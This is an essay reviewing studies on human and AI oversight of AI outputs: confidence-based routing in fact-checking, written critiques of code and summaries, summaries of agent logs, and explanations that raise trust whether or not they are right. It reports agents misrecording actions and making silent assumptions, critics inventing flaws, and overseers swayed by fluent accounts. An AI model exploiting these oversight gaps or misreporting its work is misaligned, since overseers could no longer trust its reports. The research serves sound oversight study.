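When the AI judged every sentence, h was 60.5% and overall accuracy was 87.7%. A majority vote of people without AI help raised these to 71.3% and 89.3%. In a further round, a majority vote of people with search results and evidence raised them to 84.5% and 91.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant, and neither people nor the AI did as well alone.

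Routing also limits what people can catch. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 15% of sentences that people judged. That is 47% of the errors, about three times as many as a random sample of that size would contain. Nobody looked at the other 125 errors because the AI was confident in them, so even perfect human judgments would have brought overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

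Another weakness is that the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows how a threshold can fail on new cases. In that study, a fast AI judge sends the cases it is uncertain about to a stronger one. With a threshold set on 78 examples, it sent only 16% of one benchmark's test cases, and accuracy was 17 points lower than the stronger judge's alone. The 78 examples happened to be easier than the test cases. The paper recommends setting the threshold with a few hundred labelled cases of the kind the system will face.

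Routing can work with a threshold fixed in advance. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a model that gives only probabilities and passes doubtful cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 new comparisons, the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. The pair did less well when an answer's style was deliberately misleading, since a judge may then be confidently wrong.

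A more cautious threshold sends people more of the AI's errors, but also more of the cases it got right. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a signal based on one language model's own confidence sent 49% of cases to human review, including about 68% of the model's errors. A combined signal sent 87% of the errors, but also 79% of all cases. Randomly selecting that many cases would have sent 79% of the errors, so most of the improvement came from sending people more cases. These figures count an error as caught once a person receives it, whether or not the person corrects it.

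### When raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, many of whom had done a lot of fact-checking by then. Without AI help, individual accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences it was 74.1%, slightly above less practised raters' accuracy with evidence.

Evidence now brought no significant improvement. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0% (p = .004). When people are right 74% of the time alone and the AI's verdicts are right 60.5% of the time, the verdicts help less, and following them too often lowers accuracy more.

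The third wave also makes the 91.3% harder to interpret. The researchers let people from the earlier experiments take part in it, so some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice. Routing in that wave, again by majority vote, reached 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with evidence, and only 88.9% with the full display.

Practice may not explain all of the improvement, since the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Better raters may have been more likely to return, and some raters had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

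Other studies suggest that people learn little about fact-checking when an AI does much of the checking for them. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested this with 961 people. One group received an AI's verdict with its sources. Another explored evidence with the AI's help but received no verdict. A third group searched for themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news.

| | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later, without help |
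|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI-guided evidence, no verdict | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy immediately, but ten days later neither group did better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. Withholding the verdict made no difference. People who had searched on their own did much better, but the researchers recruited them later rather than randomly assigning them with the others. Only 46% of them completed the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been the most capable or motivated.

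*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise found no lasting gain in skill. It followed 67 people who discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. Their accuracy before getting the AI's help was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepMind's raters may have improved because many had spent hours checking sentences without the AI, although the DeepMind study did not test this.

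### Checking facts with the AI's probability in view

DeepMind's experiment had no group that saw only a score. A study by economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, at the time, Purdue University tested something close to that. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) showed people statements based on Wikipedia with GPT-4o's probability that each was true, but no reasons. People could search the web, and the researchers had adjusted the probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

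Their method rests on a single curve, V(x), which they call a sufficient statistic. It gives the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see a probability of x. Without people, the AI would be right with probability

max(x, 1 − x),

since it would call a statement true when x is above one half and false otherwise. The best policy is to let the AI decide wherever this exceeds V(x), and to send the remaining statements to people.

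The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. At x = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. A second experiment then tested policies based on the curve.

| | Probability hidden | Probability shown |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every statement | 68.9% | 72.3% |
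| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | 74.7% | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of cases. Showing people its probability helped considerably when they judged every case, and a simpler display with only three values, like a traffic light, did just as well (72.5%). When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no significant difference.

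The shape of the curve explains why. On the statements that people judge, the benefit of showing each probability instead of only the average is

E[V(x)] − V(E[x]),

where E is the average over those statements. If V is a straight line over that range, the two terms are equal and the benefit is zero. Between 0.33 and 0.69, the estimated curve was nearly straight. Routing had already used most of the information in the score, as it had on DeepMind's 280 sentences.

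DeepMind's raters relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts, but people in this study relied on the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Seeing the probability also reduced people's effort by around a tenth, measured by things like time spent and use of outside sources, but this did little harm to their judgments.

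The two findings are compatible, partly because they cover different cases. The MIT participants saw many statements on which the AI was confident and usually right, so they lost accuracy by ignoring it. DeepMind's comparison covered only cases where the AI was unsure and often wrong. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, not on its wording, so it cannot predict how a written explanation would affect accuracy.

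An August 2026 version of the paper estimates how a better AI would change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of the statements. Under the best policy, people would judge 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would add 0.4 points to overall accuracy, down from 2.3. If people judged every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

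These figures are predictions from the original curve and haven't been tested in a new experiment with people. They also depend on the labels being right. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the cases where Sol disagreed with the official label, and in 12 of them the label was wrong or ambiguous. If the other disagreements are similar, faulty labels affect about 8% of all the statements, far more than the 0.4 points that people are predicted to add.

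## Written critiques that point to flaws in summaries and code

DeepMind's fact-checkers saw material the AI had gathered but had to work out for themselves whether a sentence was wrong. A written critique gives people more help by explaining why an output may be wrong and where to look. In two OpenAI experiments, people found more flaws when they had a language model's critiques than when they worked without help. But neither study's main result compares critiques with a score alone, and the models that write critiques also report flaws that don't exist.

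### One bug, three kinds of help

This function should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but it has a bug. `a % b` gives the remainder from dividing a by b.

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

| Aid | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Score | 4 out of 10 |
| Rationale defending the code | The function uses Euclid's method. It keeps taking remainders until b reaches 0, then returns a. |
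| Critique | Last line: b never changes. gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(14, 21), which calls gcd(14, 21) again, without end. |

The score gives the reviewer a reason to look harder but doesn't show where to start. The rationale describes Euclid's method correctly, but the code doesn't implement it. The critique is adapted from one by Claude Haiku that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) uses as an example. The reviewer can check it in seconds. Dividing 14 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, so the function keeps calling itself with the same numbers. Writing `gcd(b, a % b)` fixes this.

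One real flaw makes a program wrong, so a reviewer who confirms the critique can reject the function without checking anything else. But refuting one complaint doesn't show that the program works. A false complaint can also be just as specific as a true one. For example, a critic might object that the repaired function fails when a is smaller than b. This is false because the first call swaps the two numbers, but the reviewer has to trace an example to find that out.

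### Flaws in summaries

Later work on critiques builds on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. Paid raters then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was.

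The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who didn't, in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the raters with critiques also found more major and critical ones.

The deliberately misleading summaries give the clearest result because their writers knew what the flaw was. The same writers also judged whether each criticism was valid.

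| Misleading summaries | No help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Going by the last two rows, invalid criticisms also rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because raters wrote more criticisms overall and the share that were valid barely changed.

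The study had no set of summaries known to be sound, so it can't show whether critiques made raters more discerning or just stricter. Raters criticised 78% of the model's own summaries when they saw critiques and 54% when they didn't, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with critiques. They may have noticed more real flaws, or the critiques may have led them to find fault without good reason. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary can be hard to distinguish from a good critique of a poor one.

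The task was also fairly easy. People need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, according to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

### Flaws a critic detects but doesn't write down

Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw. This let them compare the model's scores with its critiques, though as ways of choosing between summaries, not as aids for an overseer.

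One experiment compared two ways of choosing the better of two generated summaries. The first used the model's score. The second used the model's critiques, with people judging whether each was valid and how serious the flaw was. The score led to better choices, so it evidently contained information about quality that the critiques left out. Its advantage did not shrink in larger models.

On arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, however, critiques did better than scores. The researchers suggest that scores for summaries may partly reflect clues such as a writer's style. If some writers make more mistakes than others, recognising their style makes the score more accurate but gives the critic no flaw to point to.

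### Bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studies critiques of Python code rather than summaries. OpenAI pays contractors to grade ChatGPT's answers and uses the grades to help train later models. The researchers built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, to help these contractors notice mistakes.

They tested it on two kinds of bug. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and checked that an existing AI critic missed each one at least some of the time. The second kind were bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers and that an earlier contractor had caught. The inserted bugs were harder to find and usually more severe. The natural ones were more realistic, but they excluded any bugs that people had overlooked, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

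Contractors reviewing the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a person's 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough critiques than those who worked alone, but they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They helped mainly by removing false complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than critiques people wrote alone.

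### Invented faults

A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs, but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is a reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it criticises, and λ is a bonus for each passage. A higher λ favours longer, more thorough critiques with more false complaints. Teams of people and CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT did at any setting. The researchers do not know which balance is best for contractors.

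An invented fault takes time to dismiss, and a developer who acts on it may replace working code with broken code. Farrag had six AI models review short programs, explain any bug and propose a fix. The models rejected some programs that had no known defect, and 35 of the 121 fixes he tested for those programs either failed the tests or didn't run.

Some flaws that critics seem to invent turn out to be real, though. Farrag investigated programs that the benchmark labelled correct but at least one model had rejected, and found 39 more with defects, 29 of which a model had already identified. On the audit's original labels, the models wrongly rejected 16.0% of sound programs when they had to explain and fix bugs. After further checks of the labels, the figure was 5.9%. Counting every unexpected complaint as a false alarm can therefore seriously underrate a good critic.

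A clear explanation may at least help people dismiss false alarms faster. Conventional bug-finding tools also produce many false alarms, and *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that explanations from language models cut the average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. This figure is only about speed, and faster checks help only if people still judge the warnings correctly.

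### Better than no help, but perhaps not better than a score

Both OpenAI studies compared critiques with no help, so they give good evidence that a critic can lead people to flaws they would otherwise miss, but not that people need the written argument. McAleese and colleagues thought that contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and a low score might have persuaded them to keep looking.

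Another of their results has the same problem. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", and asked people to review the ones it criticised. In 24% of these, people agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" examples without critiques, the figure was 6%. But CriticGPT both selected the doubtful examples and explained what was wrong with them. They could have selected examples using a score instead, as DeepMind did when it used its AI's confidence to send the least certain verdicts to people.

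One smaller experiment measured whether critiques improved people's final judgments. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs, but only one critique per solution, and the critic missed the bugs, so contractors still had to find them on their own. This was an early critic, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

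McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to score how likely it was that somebody had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critiques therefore contained information that the score lacked. The reverse was true for summaries, which is a reason to show both.

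In a direct test, people would review the same outputs, some of them flawed, with one of three aids: a score, a mark beside the suspicious line, or that mark plus a written critique. Comparing the last two groups would show how much more the critique helps people catch flaws than the mark alone.

### Newer critics

Current models are much better at finding bugs. Farrag compared reviews where the six models gave only a verdict with reviews where they also had to explain and fix any bug.

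| | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs rejected | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Sensitivity (d′) is about 4 in both columns, and the criterion (c) moves from roughly +0.3 to +0.4. Asking for a critique made the models slightly more likely to reject programs but no better at telling good ones from bad ones. Any benefit would have to come from what the critique gives its reader. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, as judged by other AI models, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how many developers would have recognised a false complaint.

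Bugs are harder to catch in larger programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first comment about 42% of the time and in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Longer lists again caught more bugs, but the study did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

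Developers had caught half of these bugs before accepting the change, and the AI caught 64.2% of the other half. Yang and colleagues conclude that people and AI together could catch

50% + 50% × 64.2% = 82.1%.

This calculation, based on two separate lists of bugs, assumes that developers would still catch everything they caught before and would also recognise every further bug the AI named. Yang and colleagues themselves cite a controlled study that gives reason to doubt this assumption. In that study, AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

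A critic that finds no errors can mislead people too. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed papers containing 145 planted errors and caught only a small fraction. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. An overseer who sees a review with no complaints needs to know whether the critic was looking for errors.

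### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject an answer but name the wrong flaw. Most tests record only the verdict, so researchers can't detect this mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that let researchers check both the verdict and the stated flaw. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialist subjects, including Lojban, an invented language. They contain long solutions, which experts checked, recording where the flawed ones went wrong.

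GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The best model identified the right flaw in 69% of flawed science solutions and 80% of flawed medical ones. A single clinician scored 34% on the medical set, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult.

In the programming dataset, correct verdicts often came with poor reasoning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in a longer version of the paper that they collected 648 arguments in which an early version of GPT-4 reached the right verdict on whether a program worked. Programmers found problems in 323 of them. These problems are also hard to spot. On a set of arguments with correct verdicts but faulty reasoning, the best model identified what was wrong 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time.

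A critique that rejects faulty work for the wrong reason may help a reviewer less than a low score would. Suppose a critic rejects the faulty divisor function but complains that it fails when b is 0. The reviewer checks, sees that the code handles that case, and may accept the function. A score of 4 out of 10 would have left the reviewer suspicious. Farrag's 99.5% suggests that current models rarely give the wrong reason on short programs with planted bugs, but it doesn't cover long programs or subjects where experts disagree about what the flaw is.

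### When the AI's rating is itself wrong

Critiques of summaries and code help people judge somebody else's work. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) instead tested whether experts could catch errors in an AI judge's own ratings. The EduPanel system rates a teaching video from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a rationale for each rating. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten such points by themselves. They then saw EduPanel's ratings and rationales, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings.

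The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors met their standards for a fair test. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the ratings that were about right. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7, so the experts could somewhat tell good ratings from bad ones but had a marked tendency to accept both. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

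The experts also had advantages that many overseers lack. They had already committed to their own ratings, and the researchers had told them to verify the AI's ratings instead of copying them. The experts kept most of their ratings, revising 21% of them where EduPanel's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was about right.

EduPanel sometimes caught mistakes the experts had missed. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake and named the stage, which anyone could then look up.

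Nobody saw a rating without a rationale, so we can't tell from the 44% whether the rationales helped. The paper describes how the researchers replaced the ratings but doesn't say whether they rewrote the rationales to match. If they left the rationales alone, an expert might have caught a false rating of 1 out of 5 because the rationale beside it praised the video. If they rewrote them, the experts caught 44% of the errors even though each came with a rationale supporting it.

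## Reading the full record of what an AI agent did

A critique shows an overseer only the flaws that the critic noticed. The fullest alternative is the log of an AI agent's work. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms, and usually records its actions with screenshots and commentary. The data processing inequality implies that no summary of this log can contain more information than the log itself. But an overseer still has to find the step that went wrong, and people often miss it. AI overseers can read every line, but a detailed account of the work can distort their decisions too.

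### Errors people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, correct or restart the agent. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

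The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed. The record itself could be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two.

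Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the record only if something seemed odd. Professional developers seem to work in a similar way. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises those interviews as showing that developers relied on spot-checking and rules of thumb instead of full review.

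Reading an agent's full record would be slow, and most of it wouldn't help. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 1,177 steps that agents took on 96 web tasks and found that only a quarter were needed to check the answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation.

### Three shorter versions of the record

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of the record, each with annotated screenshots. Participants could still open the full record when judging whether finished answers were correct.

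| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

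People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One participant wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right websites in the right order without showing that it misread a price on one of them. The specification drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet, but some participants had trouble connecting it to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often.

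The ranking is tentative because each type of summary came with its own three tasks. The wrong answers shown with flowcharts may have been harder to spot in any format.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full record. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web.

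The paper reports averages, from which the counts in this table follow.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
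| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy (g = 0.18) came from two fewer needless rejections. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), although the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary record, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, and a second reviewer could have used that doubt to decide what to recheck. With the new interface the difference disappeared, because people became more confident in the errors they missed (g = 0.85, with an interval that only just excludes zero). The interface improved what *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people who supervise coding agents, calls perceived oversight, meaning how careful and successful people think they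 were. It did not improve effective oversight, meaning whether they found and dealt with the defect.

The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

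Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL, an interface that shows people the agent's sources instead of its claims. It reopens the web pages the agent relied on, with its searches and filters still in place. In a test with 14 people, average time on correctly completed tasks fell from 168 seconds with the ordinary display to 130 seconds with HANSEL. People corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .29). Both interfaces made checking easier, but neither study was large enough to detect a modest improvement in the number of errors caught.

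### AI overseers that reject correct work

An AI overseer can read a long record in full, but it may respond to the record's form as well as its contents. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of an assistant's checks made some AI overseers reject more correct work without making them miss errors. Three of the five overseers accounted for most of this effect across 4,551 judgments. The accounts were templates rather than logs of real work.

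Much of the problem came from a missing label. One task asked for a French restaurant in Nashville that was good on budget, food and service, and the correct choice was Le Sel. The evidence included a complaint about an expensive, poor meal at another candidate, Chateau West, but in one condition nothing showed which restaurant the complaint was about. An overseer that rejected Le Sel for this reason was being reasonably cautious.

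Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced these rejections. With the most elaborate account, the three susceptible models' rates of rejecting correct recommendations fell from 96% to 65%, from 75% to 54%, and from 58% to 30%. Without the names, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't match a review to a restaurant, and with the names they never gave that reason.

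The account still had an effect when the reviews were labelled, however. The most susceptible model rejected 25% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 65% when it saw the most elaborate one. About half of the remaining reasons treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. The model's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, about the same as the 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

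Chen and colleagues also calculate that, among 1,000 recommendations without labels, half of them wrong, a detailed account would lead the five overseers to catch about 7 more errors but reject 105 more correct recommendations. The detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

### AI judges that became more lenient

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect with a different kind of text. A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short explanations of its forecasts and also judged the explanations.

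In one experiment, the judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. The researchers had corrupted half of the cases by replacing the household's recent consumption with figures that made no sense for the season. For winter weeks, they set the latest figure to about 51 kWh, when the household averaged about 177. The judges could see these figures, but they flagged only 30% of the corrupted forecasts that came without an explanation and 15% of those that came with one. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 55% to 29% when an explanation was included, and GPT-4o's from 5% to 1%.

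Signal detection theory shows how the two studies relate. The table uses Chen and colleagues' results without labels and reverses the sign of their c. The d′ and c for the forecasts follow from the published rates.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, no account | 61% | 1% | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Restaurants, most elaborate account | 40% | 0% | 2.7 | +1.6 |
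| Forecasts, no explanation | 95% | 70% | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Forecasts, with explanation | 98% | 85% | 1.1 | −1.6 |

In both studies the text mainly shifted the criterion, towards rejection for the restaurants and towards acceptance for the forecasts. The forecast figures combine two very different judges, but DeepSeek-R1 alone shows the same pattern, with sensitivity (d′) going from about 1.4 to 1.3 and the criterion (c) from −0.6 to −1.2. The restaurant study is less informative about sensitivity because its overseers caught every error when they saw the most elaborate account, which makes d′ depend on the usual correction for perfect scores.

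### An explanation of the wrong forecast

Another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. The judges estimated how large a forecast's error would be, with no explanation, the correct explanation, or one written for a different week. The mismatched explanation served as a placebo because it was just as fluent but contained no information about the forecast being judged.

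| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |

Neither text significantly improved accuracy, and confidence did not differ significantly between them. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever it contains. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the mismatched text's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = .051) and the judges differed. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose mostly with the correct explanation, while GPT-4o's rose only with the mismatched one.

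### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is that evidence against a wrong output was easier to find in the restaurant tasks than in the forecasts. A review always contradicted the wrong recommendation, and an overseer had only a handful of reviews to read. To spot a corrupted forecast, a judge had to recognise that the figures were implausible for the time of year.

Real agent records may be closer to the second case, even when they contain a direct contradiction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs included evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Organising the records better may help. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) grouped the evidence from coding agents' work by activity and linked it to its source. Eight AI monitors were mostly better at identifying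 decisions that a user should check when they read the grouped evidence than when they read the original material.

People also had reason to respond differently to the texts. The restaurant accounts listed checks that the assistant had supposedly made, and the overseers were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, so each extra claim gave them something else to check. The forecast explanations were meant to help a lay reader decide how far to trust the forecast. One published example includes the forecasting model's past accuracy and the conclusion that the reader "can reasonably trust the prediction". Past accuracy is a poor reason to trust a forecast based on corrupt inputs, but a judge might still find it reassuring.

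The studies also used different models, and the differences between models within each study were large. Nobody has yet varied the instructions, the text and the visibility of the evidence in a single experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

### From AI overseers to people

Neither study tested people. Lukassen and colleagues think the harm could be greater with human readers, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text, but they call for experiments to test this.

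Language models can reproduce some human results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated a study in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without an AI's feedback. The models could show whether an effect existed and its direction, but not reliably its size. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which used AI models in place of participants in explanation studies, cautions that its accuracy plots do not establish that the models replicate comparisons that were not statistically significant in humans. This limitation is serious here because many human findings on explanations are null results.

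AI and human overseers can also differ when they receive the same material. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. It followed the law more strictly than the judges did, and its decisions resembled those of students.

The people who checked Magentic-UI's answers behaved more like the forecast judges than the restaurant overseers. With the ordinary record, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers and rejected only 2 of 24 right ones. They also skimmed, while the restaurant overseers seem to have tried to confirm each claim. A longer record may therefore make an AI overseer stricter but leave a person with more unread text. Chen and colleagues plan to release their 19 tasks, so other researchers could show people the same recommendations and accounts.

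## Explanations that convince whether or not they are right

Recent experiments partly support the common criticism that AI explanations persuade people to accept answers without helping them tell which are right. Explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI, even when it is wrong, but some also contain useful information. Showing people arguments both for and against an answer is a promising remedy, although some kinds of error persist.

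Bayes' rule gives a precise way to separate information from persuasion. Someone who finds an explanation convincing should update as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong),

where the odds are those that the AI's answer is right. If right and wrong answers come with convincing explanations equally often, the fraction is 1, and a convincing explanation is no reason to change one's mind. If the fraction is 1.2, a reader who started at 50% should move to about 55%. Any larger shift is persuasion.

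### Exam problems that people could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted to study people who had to rely on the explanation because they couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, four of which were wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

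Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the explanations and the arguments for and against afterwards. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

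| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

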